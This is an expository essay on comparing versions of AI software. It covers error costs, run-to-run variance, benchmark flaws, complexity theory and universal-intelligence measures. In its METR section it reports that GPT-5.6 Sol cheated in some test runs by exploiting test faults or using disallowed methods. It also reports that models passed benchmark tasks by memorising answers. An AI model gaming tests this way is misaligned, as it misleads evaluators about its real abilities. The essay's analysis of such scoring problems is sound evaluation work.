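An error rate gives every error the same weight. Suppose the incumbent makes 10 errors in 1,000 translations, each of which costs £1 to put right. A candidate makes only 5, but one of them drops the word "not" from a contract and costs £100. The candidate halves the error rate but raises the total cost of errors from £10 to £104. A tester can account for this by multiplying the number of errors of each kind by the cost per error and adding up the results, but somebody has to set the costs, and different users will set them differently.

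Yu and colleagues' results include a real, though milder, case. With one prompt and set of queries, moving from Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5 Flash raised the share of exactly right grades from 52.9 to 54.1 per cent, but the average distance from the human grade also rose, from 0.627 to 0.638. The newer model made fewer mistakes, but they were larger on average, at 1.39 grades instead of 1.33. Someone who mainly wants to avoid large errors might therefore keep the older model, even though the newer one is better for exact grades.

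A program can also decline to answer, which is usually less harmful than a wrong answer but less useful than a right one. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* presents a method that lets a model decline unanswerable questions about images. The developers decide how readily it declines by measuring how many questions it would decline that it previously answered correctly.

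### Variation between runs and equal budgets

Even an unchanged program can appear to get better at some tasks and worse at others. If it solves each of 20 tasks half the time, on average 5 will go from failed to solved between two runs, and 5 from solved to failed. Testers can estimate this effect by running the current version twice before comparing it with a candidate.

Bjarnason and colleagues found that over ten runs of an identical agent, the highest and lowest scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Scores varied even when they set the models always to choose the most likely next piece of text, because the software that runs a model can still introduce small differences, and a single early difference can change the steps an agent takes afterward. According to *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), their analysis implies that a tester needs about 9 runs of the whole benchmark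 to detect a 2-point gain and about 36 to detect a 1-point gain.

Newer models' scores also vary from run to run. In *EvoWeb* (2026), a test of how well agents build and update web applications, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored only 0.001 apart, while each model's own score varied by about 0.025, so the test doesn't show which is better.

Both versions also need the same budget of time, computation and attempts. The agent that solved 34.4 per cent of tasks on one attempt could reach 52.9 per cent with five, if there were a way to pick out the successful attempt. A tester who gave the old version one attempt and the new version five could therefore report a gain of 18.5 points even if the software had not changed.

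Unfinished work can also count as an error when a test has a fixed budget. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), the model Kimi K3 solved one engineering problem in all five attempts when it answered in a single pass. Inside the OpenHands agent harness, it used up its text allowance in all five attempts without submitting an answer that the testers could score. The harness made the model worse at that budget, but might not have at a larger one. Where practical, testers should compare error rates at several budgets.

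### How a scoring rule can decide the result

METR expresses an AI model's reliability as a time horizon. It estimates how long each test task would take a skilled person, then fits a curve that relates task length to the model's chance of success. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50 per cent chance of success. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that the figure does not describe how long the model can keep running. A model with a two-hour horizon might need only ten minutes for a task that would take a person two hours.

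Most employers would want a success rate above 50 per cent, and the horizon for 80 per cent can be far shorter. METR's curve has the form

odds of success = (h / t)^β

where h is the 50 per cent horizon, t is the time a person would need, and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. An 80 per cent chance of success means odds of 4 to 1, so the 80 per cent horizon is h divided by 4^(1/β). If β is 1, it is a quarter of the 50 per cent horizon. If β is 0.5, it is a sixteenth. With these illustrative values, a 50 per cent horizon of 11.3 hours would correspond to an 80 per cent horizon of either 2.8 hours or 42 minutes.

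A shallow curve also makes the 50 per cent horizon sensitive to small changes in the results, such as how a few disputed runs are treated. If β is 0.5, doubling the odds of success at every length quadruples the horizon.

METR (2026) ran into this problem in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In some runs the model cheated by exploiting faults in the test or using methods the task did not allow. METR calculated the horizon in three ways.

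| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50 per cent time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR normally counts such runs as failures, but it considered none of the three figures a robust measure of the model's abilities. The highest was well beyond the range that METR's tasks can measure. Based on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, METR believed that the model was not significantly ahead of the best existing systems.

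Each scoring rule has a weakness. Counting the runs as failures makes sense for a user who needs the work done within the task's rules, but it may underestimate a model that could have solved the task honestly. Counting them as successes gives credit for work the model did not do. Leaving them out assumes that the disputed runs resemble the others, and in this case it removed all the data for several long tasks that mattered most to the estimate. Testers who compare an incumbent with a candidate should choose the rule before they see the scores and apply it to both. If another reasonable rule would reverse the result, they should report that too.

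Undisputed tests can also have wide margins of error. METR estimated a time horizon of 162 minutes for an earlier model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. A successor would need a much longer horizon before anyone could be confident that it was better by this measure.

### Faulty tests and answer keys

A measured error may come from a flaw in the benchmark rather than in the software. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of that benchmark's 500 tasks, chosen because an earlier OpenAI model had not solved them consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 (59.4 per cent).

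In 35.5 per cent of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. One test required a function named `get_annotation`, a name that the task description never mentioned. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for features that the description left out. For example, one description covered a single bug, while the tests required fixes for three.

The 59.4 per cent figure does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI deliberately chose difficult tasks. But the 82 faulty tasks alone make up 16.4 per cent of the benchmark. If no honest solution could pass them, the highest honest score would be 83.6 per cent. The best published score at the time was already 80.9 per cent, so much of the remaining error may have been due to faulty tests.

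Some models could pass faulty tests because they had seen the answers in training. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI's reviewers considered almost impossible, and that every leading model it examined could reproduce some of the original fixes or task descriptions. A candidate might therefore beat the incumbent by remembering more of the benchmark, without being better at programming. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but according to NeuronFeed, OpenAI later audited that benchmark and found serious faults in about 30 per cent of its 731 public tasks.

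Even tests written by experts can contain errors. FrontierMath consists of very difficult mathematics problems that specialists wrote and checked. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. A corrected version followed in June after human review. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that 135 problems were corrected and 12 removed, together 42 per cent of the original set. Backlist, a news site, reports that the models' scores rose but their rankings stayed broadly similar.

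A simple calculation explains why rankings can survive faults that distort the scores. Suppose the answer key is wrong for a share f of the tasks, no model happens to give the wrong answer in the key, and the faults are unrelated to difficulty. A model with a true error rate of e will then have a measured rate of

f + (1 − f)e

If f is 5 per cent, a true error rate of 10 per cent appears as 14.5 per cent, and a true rate of 5 per cent appears as 9.75 per cent. The better model still ranks first, but its error rate appears only about a third lower than the other's when it is actually half. A perfect model would still have a measured error rate of 5 per cent, so faulty keys matter most when models are close to a perfect score. The calculation fails if one model has memorised the key.

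A faulty test can also make a program look better than it is by accepting wrong answers. An audit like OpenAI's, which covers tasks that models usually fail, will mostly miss such tests because models appear to pass them. To find them, auditors also have to check a random sample of the successes.

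## Why complexity classes cannot rank general-purpose systems

General-purpose software does not meet the conditions on which complexity classes depend, so the classes cannot rank it. They come from complexity theory, the study of how the resources needed to solve a problem grow with its size. Unlike measured speeds and error rates, a ranking based on complexity classes seems not to depend on the tasks that testers choose, because the theory's results are theorems. In Yampolskiy's definition of improvement, a gain counts as fundamental if it crosses from one complexity class to another. This makes sense for a program with one precisely stated task.

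### What a complexity class describes

Complexity theorists mostly study decision problems, which are infinite collections of yes-or-no questions of the same form. *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty* (Dean and Naibo, 2024) gives the example of primality. "Is 97 prime?" is one instance and "Is 667,071 prime?" is another. An algorithm solves the problem only if it answers every instance correctly.

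Longer numbers take longer to test, so theorists express running time as a function of the input's size, n, which here is the number of digits. Two inputs of the same size can also take different times. The worst-case running time is the longest that the algorithm takes on any input of size n. Big-O notation then reduces this function to a growth rate. A running time T(n) is O(f(n)) if there are positive constants c and n₀ such that

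T(n) ≤ c · f(n) for every n ≥ n₀

For example, 3n² and 500n² + 40n are both O(n²). The constant c absorbs the multipliers, and n₀ allows exceptions for small inputs.

The class P contains the decision problems that some algorithm can solve in polynomial time, meaning O(n^k) for some fixed k. The class NP contains those for which a proposed solution is quick to check, even if it is hard to find. One example is whether a van can visit a list of addresses and return to its starting point within 200 kilometres. Checking a route only requires adding up the distances, but finding one by trying every order takes too long for long lists. There are about 6 × 10¹⁶ round trips through 20 addresses, and a computer that checked a billion a second would need almost two years. With 30 addresses, it would need about 140 trillion years. Much faster methods exist, but nobody knows one that always finishes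 in polynomial time.

Every problem in P is also in NP. Nobody has proved whether every problem in NP is also in P, but Aaronson (2011) writes in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* that essentially all complexity theorists assume some are not (P ≠ NP). The van problem is NP-complete, which means a polynomial-time algorithm for it would provide one for every problem in NP.

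Complexity classes contain problems, not programs. Testing whether a number is prime by trying every possible divisor takes time that grows exponentially with the number of digits. In 2002 Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena published an algorithm and proved that it always gives the right answer in polynomial time. This showed that primality testing had always been in P. A program that replaced trial division with their method would have made the kind of gain that Yampolskiy calls fundamental, but the problem's class would have stayed the same.

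### Conditions that general-purpose software does not meet

Ranking two programs by growth rate requires a single, fully specified problem with infinitely many instances, a fixed standard for a correct answer, and a willingness to judge each program by its worst input of each size. All three conditions can be met when comparing primality testers, but none can when comparing agents that write code, solve mathematics problems and translate contracts.

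Such an agent faces many problems, and some of them, such as producing a good translation, have no formal definition. Even where the definitions exist, combining the problems into one does not help rank versions of the agent. Suppose a program sorts lists and also finds the shortest delivery routes. One could treat this as a single problem by starting each input with a label that identifies the task. The worst-case growth rate would then depend on route planning, which is much harder than sorting. That rate would stay the same if a new version sorted in n log n steps instead of n². It would also stay the same if the new version took n⁵ steps, which would make it too slow to use on long lists.

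Complexity classes also require problems with infinitely many instances, but real tasks have a limited size. Aaronson illustrates this difficulty with an imaginary look-up table. He assumes that two people would never exchange more than 10²⁰ bits before deciding whether the other was conscious. A table could then list every possible conversation up to that length, with a suitable next reply for each. It would be too large to fit in the observable universe, but it would be finite, so a program could in principle hold a convincing conversation just by reading from it.

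The same reasoning applies to any finite test set. A program that stores the answers to 500 questions can find each one within a fixed number of steps, so it runs in constant time, or O(1), the lowest possible growth rate. OpenAI found that models had done this to a limited extent by memorising part of SWE-bench Verified.

Aaronson responds by asking how the required resources grow as the conversation gets longer. The look-up table grows exponentially, while a more intelligent program might not. But he is unsure whether it makes sense to extend a conversation test to arbitrary lengths, since people can hold only finite conversations. Chess raises a similar problem, because its complexity would not help anyone choose between two chess programs. Perfect play on an ordinary board takes constant time in theory, since there are finitely many positions, and chess generalised to boards of any size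 requires exponential time.

The basic theory also ignores partial success, so a route 2 per cent longer than the shortest counts as a failure. Approximation ratios account for near misses, but a worst-case ratio may not distinguish between two programs. For instance, when a direct journey is never longer than a detour, a method from 1976 guarantees a route at most 50 per cent longer than the shortest. Two route planners might both have that guarantee even if one normally finds shorter routes than the other.

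### When the worst case misleads

Typical inputs can be far easier than the worst ones. Roughgarden (2020), in *Beyond the Worst-Case Analysis of Algorithms (Introduction)*, gives the example of linear programming, the problem of finding the best value of a linear quantity under linear constraints, such as the cheapest mix of feeds that meets an animal's nutritional needs. George Dantzig's simplex method, from the 1940s, routinely solves such problems with millions of variables. In 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty constructed artificial examples on which it takes exponential time. A later algorithm, the ellipsoid method, takes polynomial time on every input, so it ranks above simplex by worst-case growth rate, but it is much less effective in practice.

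Worst-case analysis can also fail to distinguish between two methods. A cache is a small, fast memory that holds pages of data. When a program requests a page that isn't in the cache, called a miss, a full cache has to discard a page to make room. One policy discards the page that has gone unused for longest, and another discards the page that arrived first. The first policy usually causes fewer misses, but for either policy there is a sequence of requests in which every request is a miss, so both have a worst-case miss rate of 100 per cent.

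Constant factors, which big-O notation hides, can also reverse a ranking, as in the earlier comparison of n² and 100 n log₂ n steps. In an extreme example from Aaronson, an exponential algorithm that takes 1.00000001ⁿ steps is faster than a polynomial one that takes n¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps until n reaches about 31 trillion. He adds that such cases are rare, and that polynomial time has coincided with practical efficiency often enough for theorists to be comfortable treating the two as equivalent. The growth rate is still one of the first things to check for a single well-defined task with large inputs.

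### Algorithms that each win on some inputs

Comparing programs can be difficult even on one narrow task. Roughgarden points out that for almost any two algorithms, each will do better than the other on some inputs. InsertionSort, for example, takes the items in a list one at a time and puts each in its place among those already sorted. Its running time grows in proportion to the list's length, n, when the list is already in order, but to n² in general. MergeSort repeatedly splits the list, sorts the parts and merges them, and its running time grows in proportion to n log n whatever the order.

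Roughgarden uses the term "performance profile" for an algorithm's results on every possible input. It is like a profile of scores across domains, but with one entry per input. Neither sorting method dominates the other, so ranking them requires summarising their profiles. Worst-case analysis keeps only the slowest result at each input size, which puts MergeSort ahead. It makes no assumption about which inputs are likely, and Roughgarden considers it well suited to general-purpose components such as a programming language's default sorting routine. But it gives a contrived input that will never occur in practice as much weight as one that occurs every day.

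Average-case analysis instead assumes a probability distribution over inputs. Suppose that, for lists of 1,000 items, MergeSort always takes 10,000 steps, while InsertionSort takes 1,000 on a sorted list and 500,000 on a reversed one. If every list is either sorted or reversed, InsertionSort is faster on average when more than about 98.2 per cent of them are sorted. The ranking therefore depends on the mix of lists a user supplies. Averaging over all possible environments would avoid choosing one user's mix, but it raises other problems. Roughgarden warns that average-case analysis can encourage algorithms that overfit the assumed distribution and perform badly on others.

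A program can sometimes provably improve itself when its inputs come from a fixed distribution. Roughgarden describes research on "self-improving algorithms", which receive independent inputs from an unknown distribution and quickly approach the performance of the best algorithm for that distribution. Researchers have achieved this for sorting, assuming each position in the list varies independently of the others. But an agent's tasks rarely come from one stable distribution, and a user's request often depends on how the agent handled the last one.

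Smoothed analysis is a compromise between average-case and worst-case analysis. An adversary chooses the hardest input it can, small random errors then alter that input, and the analyst calculates the average running time over those errors. Contrived inputs often stop being hard when their numbers change slightly, which helps to explain why the simplex method works so well. The approach assumes that inputs contain small random errors, which is reasonable for measurements but much less so for source code, where changing one character can stop a program from running.

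An analyst can also describe the structure that makes some inputs easy. For caches, Roughgarden presents a theorem from 2005 by Susanne Albers and colleagues. Let k be the number of pages that fit in the cache, and w the length of the shortest run of requests that can include k + 1 different pages. If a further technical condition on the requests holds, the policy of discarding the least recently used page has a long-run miss rate of at most

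(k − 1) / (w − 2)

If any n consecutive requests involve at most √n (rounded up) different pages, then a cache with room for 100 pages has w = 10,001 and a miss rate of at most about 1 per cent. First-in, first-out does not always meet the bound, so the theorem distinguishes two methods that worst-case analysis rates as equal. However, its measure was designed for caches and would be of no use for comparing translators.

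Instance optimality is the most demanding standard. Fagin, Lotem and Naor (2001), in *Optimal Aggregation Algorithms for Middleware*, defined it while studying how to find the database entries with the highest combined grades, such as the images that are both reddest and roundest. An algorithm X is instance optimal if there are constants c and c′ such that

cost(X, z) ≤ c · cost(Y, z) + c′

for every rival Y in a stated class of algorithms and every input z in a stated class of inputs. X must also belong to the same class as its rivals.

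This is close to dominance but allows a margin. If c is 3, a rival could still be three times faster on every input. The choice of rivals also matters, because for almost any input some algorithm will do well by luck. Fagin and colleagues proved their algorithm instance optimal over all databases only after excluding rivals that make very lucky guesses. For general-purpose software, one would have to specify the permitted rivals and a common measure of resource use for every task. The system would then have to come within a constant factor of every permitted specialist, including the best chess program at chess and the best poker program at poker.

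### Does complexity limit machine intelligence?

Some researchers have used complexity theory to argue about how far software can improve, which is a different question from how to rank two versions. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), the computer scientist Toby Walsh argues against the idea that self-improving machines will undergo runaway, exponential growth in intelligence. One of his arguments is that even exponential gains in performance would not be enough to solve some problems. If a program finds routes by trying every order of addresses, making it 1,000 times faster lets it handle only 22 addresses in the time it previously needed for 20. No gain in speed will let a program solve an undecidable problem, one that no algorithm can answer correctly for every input.

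Walsh admits that much of complexity theory concerns worst cases and that AI often relies on heuristics, methods that work well in practice without a guarantee. He replies that heuristics also have limits, so even a superhuman intelligence could not solve some classes of problem well. This is a reasonable case for limits on particular tasks, but it doesn't show that those tasks matter to intelligence or that machines will reach the limits soon. Walsh expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years.

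Yampolskiy had made a stronger claim in 2015. He wrote that, assuming P ≠ NP, some classes of problem will always be only approximately solvable, and better solutions to them will come from more hardware, not higher intelligence. But a better algorithm can find shorter routes on the same hardware, which counts as an improvement under Yampolskiy's own definition. Some large instances have even been solved exactly. In 2006 a team that included David Applegate and William Cook found a route through 85,900 points, in a problem from chip manufacture, and proved that no shorter one existed. They succeeded mainly because of better algorithms, since no amount of hardware would have let them try every order.

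Yampolskiy (2017) was more optimistic than Walsh. In his reply, *The Singularity May Be Near*, he argued that a machine does not have to solve undecidable problems to be superintelligent, and that there are plenty of solvable problems at every level of difficulty. This is a good answer to Walsh's argument, because a system can keep improving for a long time without solving everything.

Yampolskiy also suggested that new kinds of computer, such as quantum computers, could avoid most of the limits, but this is much less convincing. Quantum computers can solve some problems in polynomial time for which nobody knows a fast classical method, but as Aaronson notes, they can't compute anything that an ordinary computer can't, and nobody has found a way for them to solve NP-complete problems in polynomial time. Yampolskiy's other suggestion, hypercomputation, would require machines that can compute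 things no ordinary computer can, even in principle. He had dismissed such machines in his 2015 paper as impossible to build in practice.

No algorithm can determine, for every mathematical statement, whether it follows from the usual axioms. Dean and Naibo conclude from this that settling open mathematical questions will remain inherently difficult for any computer, as it is for people. Limiting the length of the proof makes the problem decidable, but Aaronson notes that it is then NP-complete.

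The theorem is correct, but it would apply equally to a system that settled ten famous conjectures a day and one that settled none, since both would leave infinitely many statements undecided. Dean and Naibo also examined three computer-assisted results published between 1997 and 2024, and described them as brute-force searches that settled statements with a simple logical form. This judgement is about the methods behind those results, and applying it to later systems would require new evidence.

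### A claimed proof that human-like AI is intractable

The most ambitious argument of this kind is in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024). The paper claims to prove that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is computationally intractable, and concludes that any AI system built in the near future is at best a "decoy".

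In their proof, van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer who can draw as many examples of human behaviour as she likes. Each example pairs a situation with something a person did in it. She must find a program, no longer than a set limit, that chooses suitable behaviour slightly more often than chance would. She need not succeed every time, as long as her chance of success is not negligible. They argue that if the task is intractable under such generous conditions, building human-like AI in the real world must be at least as hard.

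They then show that a fast method for this task would also solve a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. In that problem, someone supplies example inputs with yes-or-no labels and promises that either a short, fast program predicts every label or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The problem is to find out which is true. One could do this by running the engineer's method on the examples and checking whether the resulting program beats chance. Since Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable under standard assumptions, no fast method for the engineer's task can exist either.

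Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, objects that the proof changes the source of its examples midway. They begin as samples of human behaviour, but the proof then requires a learning method that works for samples from any distribution a computer can generate in polynomial time. It therefore shows that each fast learning method fails on at least one distribution, but not that human behaviour is such a distribution.

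Guerzhoy replaces human behaviour in the proof with the classification of pictures in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would show that learning to classify ImageNet is intractable, although neural networks have done it well since 2012. The same argument would also show that learning whether a picture's average brightness is above or below a fixed value is intractable, even though this is easy.

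Van Rooij and her colleagues stress that they consider only distributions a computer can sample efficiently. Guerzhoy replies that these still include examples that look nothing like human behaviour, such as the output of a cryptographic function designed to be impossible to reverse. He also rejects the argument from generous conditions, because requiring the engineer to cope with any distribution may have made her task harder than the real one.

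Guerzhoy's objection defeats the published proof, but he does not claim to have shown that human-like AI is achievable. A repaired proof would need a mathematical definition of human-like behaviour. It would also have to account for inductive bias, a learning method's built-in tendency to find some patterns more easily than others. A method that fails on arbitrary data may do well on human data because its bias suits that data. One could instead try to prove that some part of human behaviour is unlearnable, for example by pointing out that people can carry out algorithms. But people have limited working memory, and the intermediate steps they write down may make their behaviour easier to learn.

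Guerzhoy (2026) adds an argument from evolution in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*. If physical processes produced human beings, and producing anything with human-level language is intractable when P ≠ NP, then either P = NP or an extraordinarily unlikely event took place on Earth. This challenges the view that human-level language is intractable for every physical process, but van Rooij and colleagues' theorem concerns only learning from examples. In addition, evolution produced one species with brains of a limited size, so its success is weak evidence about how difficulty grows as problems get larger.

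Even a correct version of the theorem would not show whether a candidate is better than the incumbent. If no feasible system could reach human-like cognition, neither of them would reach it, but one could still write better code or translate more accurately than the other.

### What complexity theory can establish

Complexity theory can set limits for particular problems, such as the minimum number of comparisons needed to sort a list in the worst case, and these limits help testers catch mistakes. If a program appears to sort arbitrary lists with fewer comparisons than the minimum, the tester has probably miscounted or the program has exploited a pattern in the test lists. Many other limits depend on the unproved assumption that P ≠ NP, so a result that appears to beat one gives strong grounds for suspecting a mistake but doesn't prove there is one.

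Some problems have a highest possible score that software has already reached. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues announced that they had solved checkers by proving that the game ends in a draw if neither side makes a mistake. Yampolskiy cites checkers as a problem on which performance cannot improve further, which is true of results against a perfect opponent. A new version of a checkers program could still use less time or memory, and it might win more games against people by choosing, among the moves that preserve the draw, those that most often lead them into mistakes.

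### AI-complete problems

Researchers have also tried to build a classification for intelligence, modelled on NP-completeness. For decades they have informally called a problem "AI-complete" if solving it would require a machine with the full range of human intelligence. Dafna Shahaf and Eyal Amir proposed a formal theory in 2007. They imagined a computer that could pass parts of a task to a person, and measured a problem's difficulty by how much work the person and the machine each had to do.

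Yampolskiy developed a similar idea in papers from 2012 and 2013. He represented human ability as an oracle, an imaginary component that answers any question a person could answer. He called a problem AI-complete if the oracle can solve it and every other problem within the oracle's ability can be converted into it in polynomial time. He argued that the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, is AI-complete because a questioner can put any such problem into words.

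These definitions depend on whose abilities the oracle has. A professional translator, a mathematician and a child can answer different questions, so the set of AI problems changes with the person chosen. The definitions also have the same problem with input size, because polynomial time describes how running time grows as inputs get ever larger, and no person can handle inputs beyond a certain length.

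Even with those details settled, AI-completeness would classify problems without measuring how close a system was to solving them. If candidate C translates slightly better than incumbent A but both fall short of the oracle, the definition does not distinguish between them. Machine translation was for many years a standard example of an AI-complete problem. Translation programs have since gone from barely usable to handling much routine work, but a pass-or-fail test of whether they had fully solved the problem would have shown no progress for most of that time.

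## Whether one scale of ability can cover every task

If testers could score a system on every possible task, they would not have to decide which tasks matter. Researchers have proposed scales for doing this, and others have proved theorems about what such scales can rank. These scales either rate very different systems as equal or depend on how much weight somebody gives each task.

### When every problem counts equally

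The best-known result is the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. It concerns search algorithms, which try one option after another to find a good one. An agent that tries different settings for its own harness is running such a search.

Under the no free lunch theorem, any two search algorithms perform equally well on average over every possible way of assigning scores to options, if each assignment counts equally. The theorem assumes that there are finitely many options and possible scores. It also assumes that an algorithm never tries the same option twice, learns about the problem only from the scores of the options it has tried, and is judged only by the scores it finds.

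Suppose a program has three settings and each one either works or fails, which makes eight possible problems. Search P tries settings 1, 2 and 3 in that order, and search Q tries them in reverse.

| Settings that work | Tries P needs | Tries Q needs |
|---|---|---|
| None | Never succeeds | Never succeeds |
| 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 and 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 and 3 | 2 | 1 |
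| All | 1 | 1 |

Each search succeeds on the first try in four problems, on the second in two and on the third in one. A search that used earlier results to choose its next setting would do no better. If setting 1 fails, four problems remain possible. Settings 2 and 3 each work in two of them, so knowing that setting 1 failed doesn't help in choosing which to try next.

Wolpert (2020) points out in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* that, averaged over all problems, an algorithm that always moves towards lower values is no better at finding low values than one that always moves towards higher ones.

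The "no free lunch" theorem ignores computing time, so a search can still improve by trying the same options in the same order but taking half as long to choose them. *When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems* (2019) adds that an algorithm that retries the same options can be systematically worse than random search. Remembering what it has already tried could improve such an algorithm without making it worse on any problem.

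### Real tasks are not uniformly distributed

The usual reply to the theorem is that nobody faces every possible problem equally often. In nearly all the problems the theorem averages over, the scores of neighbouring options are as unrelated as if a coin toss had decided each one. Real problems have patterns. For instance, a small change to a prompt often makes only a small difference to the results.

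Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, describe exactly when the theorem applies to a smaller collection of equally likely problems. The collection must be closed under permutation, which means that shuffling the scores among a problem's options always produces a problem that is also in the collection. The three problems in which exactly one setting works form such a collection, and P and Q both need two tries on average. If the problem in which only setting 3 works never occurs, on average P needs 1.5 tries and Q needs 2.5.

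Few collections are closed in this way. The eight problems with three settings can form 255 collections, of which 15 are closed. With ten settings, 2,047 are closed out of about 10³⁰⁸. These counts alone don't show that real problems escape the theorem, but Igel and Toussaint add that the kinds of problem people meet in practice are unlikely to form closed collections. For problems whose options are real numbers, *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) finds that no such theorem holds outside a few extreme cases.

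Wolpert does not claim that real problems are uniformly distributed. He argues that their being non-uniform does not, by itself, tell anyone which algorithm to use. If the missing problem were the one in which only setting 1 works, Q would beat P. An algorithm's chance of reaching a given level of performance is

Σ P(f) · D(f), summed over every problem f

where P(f) is the probability of meeting problem f and D(f) is the algorithm's chance of reaching that level on it. P(f) depends only on the world and D(f) only on the algorithm, so an algorithm does well when its strengths match the problems it meets.

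The same reasoning applies to choosing a method by its test results. Wolpert compares a scientist who picks the learning method that did best on held-back data with another who picks the one that did worst. Averaged over all possible problems, the two do equally well on new data. Almost everyone would prefer the first scientist's approach, but that preference depends on an assumption about how real problems relate to the methods being compared, and Wolpert writes that nobody has ever formalised it. Anyone who adopts a candidate because of its scores on past tasks makes this kind of assumption.

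### Weighting tasks by simplicity

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, proposed a scale that covers every computable task but gives more weight to simpler ones. They start from an informal definition of intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent here is anything that chooses actions, and an environment is anything that responds to each action with an observation and a reward. A game of chess is an environment that might give a reward of 1 for a win. The agent's score is

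Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

The symbols have these meanings:

- π is the agent, a rule that chooses each action on the basis of everything that has happened so far;
- μ is one environment;
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1;
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in environment μ;
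- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen reference machine, an idealised computer that can run any program;
- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

Each extra bit in an environment's description halves its weight, so an environment with a 10-bit description counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit description. Equal weights are impossible because there are infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter weighted environments by simplicity because they consider Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations, part of intelligence.

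The chess computer Deep Blue would score very low on Legg and Hutter's scale because it could only play chess. They rank it below a basic program that records which action has earned the most reward after each observation. AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment consistent with what it has seen and plans accordingly, would get the highest possible score.

By this measure, candidate B is no improvement on A, even though it gives the same answers in half the time, because the formula has no term for computing time. Legg and Hutter left it out deliberately. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call the rat more intelligent just because its brain was smaller. Other researchers disagree. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) cites Pei Wang's definition of intelligence as adapting to an environment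 with insufficient knowledge and resources.

Legg and Hutter argue that the no-free-lunch theorem does not apply to their measure because they do not weight all tasks equally. They are right, but their weights are still an assumption about which tasks matter. Wolpert makes the same point about a later attempt to refute his theorem by giving simpler tasks more weight.

No program can calculate K for every environment, so nobody can use the formula directly as a test. Legg and Veness (2011) therefore attempted a workable approximation in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*.

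### How the ranking depends on the reference machine

The length of a description depends on the language it is written in. Any general-purpose machine can run another's programs with a translator, so the values of K on two reference machines differ by at most a constant. But K is in the exponent of an environment's weight, so a 20-bit translator can change that weight by a factor of up to about a million.

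Yampolskiy's chess and poker programs illustrate how a ranking can depend on the machine used to measure description length. Suppose the chess program scores 0.9 in chess and 0.1 in poker, the poker program scores the reverse, and the two do equally well on every other task. If the description of chess is two bits shorter than that of poker, chess gets four times the weight. With poker's weight set to 1, the chess program then leads by 3.7 to 1.3 across the two games. On a machine where poker's description is two bits shorter, the poker program leads by the same margin.

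Legg and Hutter acknowledged that changing the machine could change the ranking, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machine was simple. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that the effect can be large. They allow any weights that give every computable environment a positive weight, so one can cut all the original weights to a thousandth of their size and give the remaining 99.9 per cent of the total to a single environment.

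Suppose an agent's first action in this environment earns it either the full reward forever or no reward at all. On a scale from 0 to 1, an agent that takes the rewarded action scores above 0.999 and one that takes the other scores below 0.001, whatever else they can do. Leike and Hutter could push AIXI's score as close to 0 as they liked by making its first action the unrewarded one, while other agents scored close to 1.

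Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that any computable agent, even one that does nothing, can score arbitrarily close to the maximum on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence under some choice of weights for the environments. These weights strongly favour an environment that gives zero reward forever once an agent acts differently from the chosen one.

Such weights are contrived, but requiring a simple reference machine to exclude them would still leave a choice of language, because a machine's simplicity depends on the language used to describe it. According to Leike and Hutter, an earlier attempt to identify a natural machine failed.

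### Why no candidate dominates any incumbent

Dominance needs no weights, but it cannot rank agents across all computable environments. Leike and Hutter showed that every agent is Pareto optimal over that class, meaning that no other agent dominates it. Hutter's 2002 proof that AIXI is Pareto optimal therefore does not set AIXI apart from other agents.

To see why, suppose that a candidate dominates an incumbent. The candidate must score higher somewhere, so at some point the two must respond differently to the same history. One can then design an environment that replays this history and gives the agent full reward for ever if it next does what the incumbent would do, and nothing otherwise. A program for this environment has to store only a finite history and one action, so the environment is computable and belongs to the class. The candidate does worse there than the incumbent, so it does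 not dominate the incumbent. Leike and Hutter call such cases "buddy environments", because each one prevents a particular agent from being dominated.

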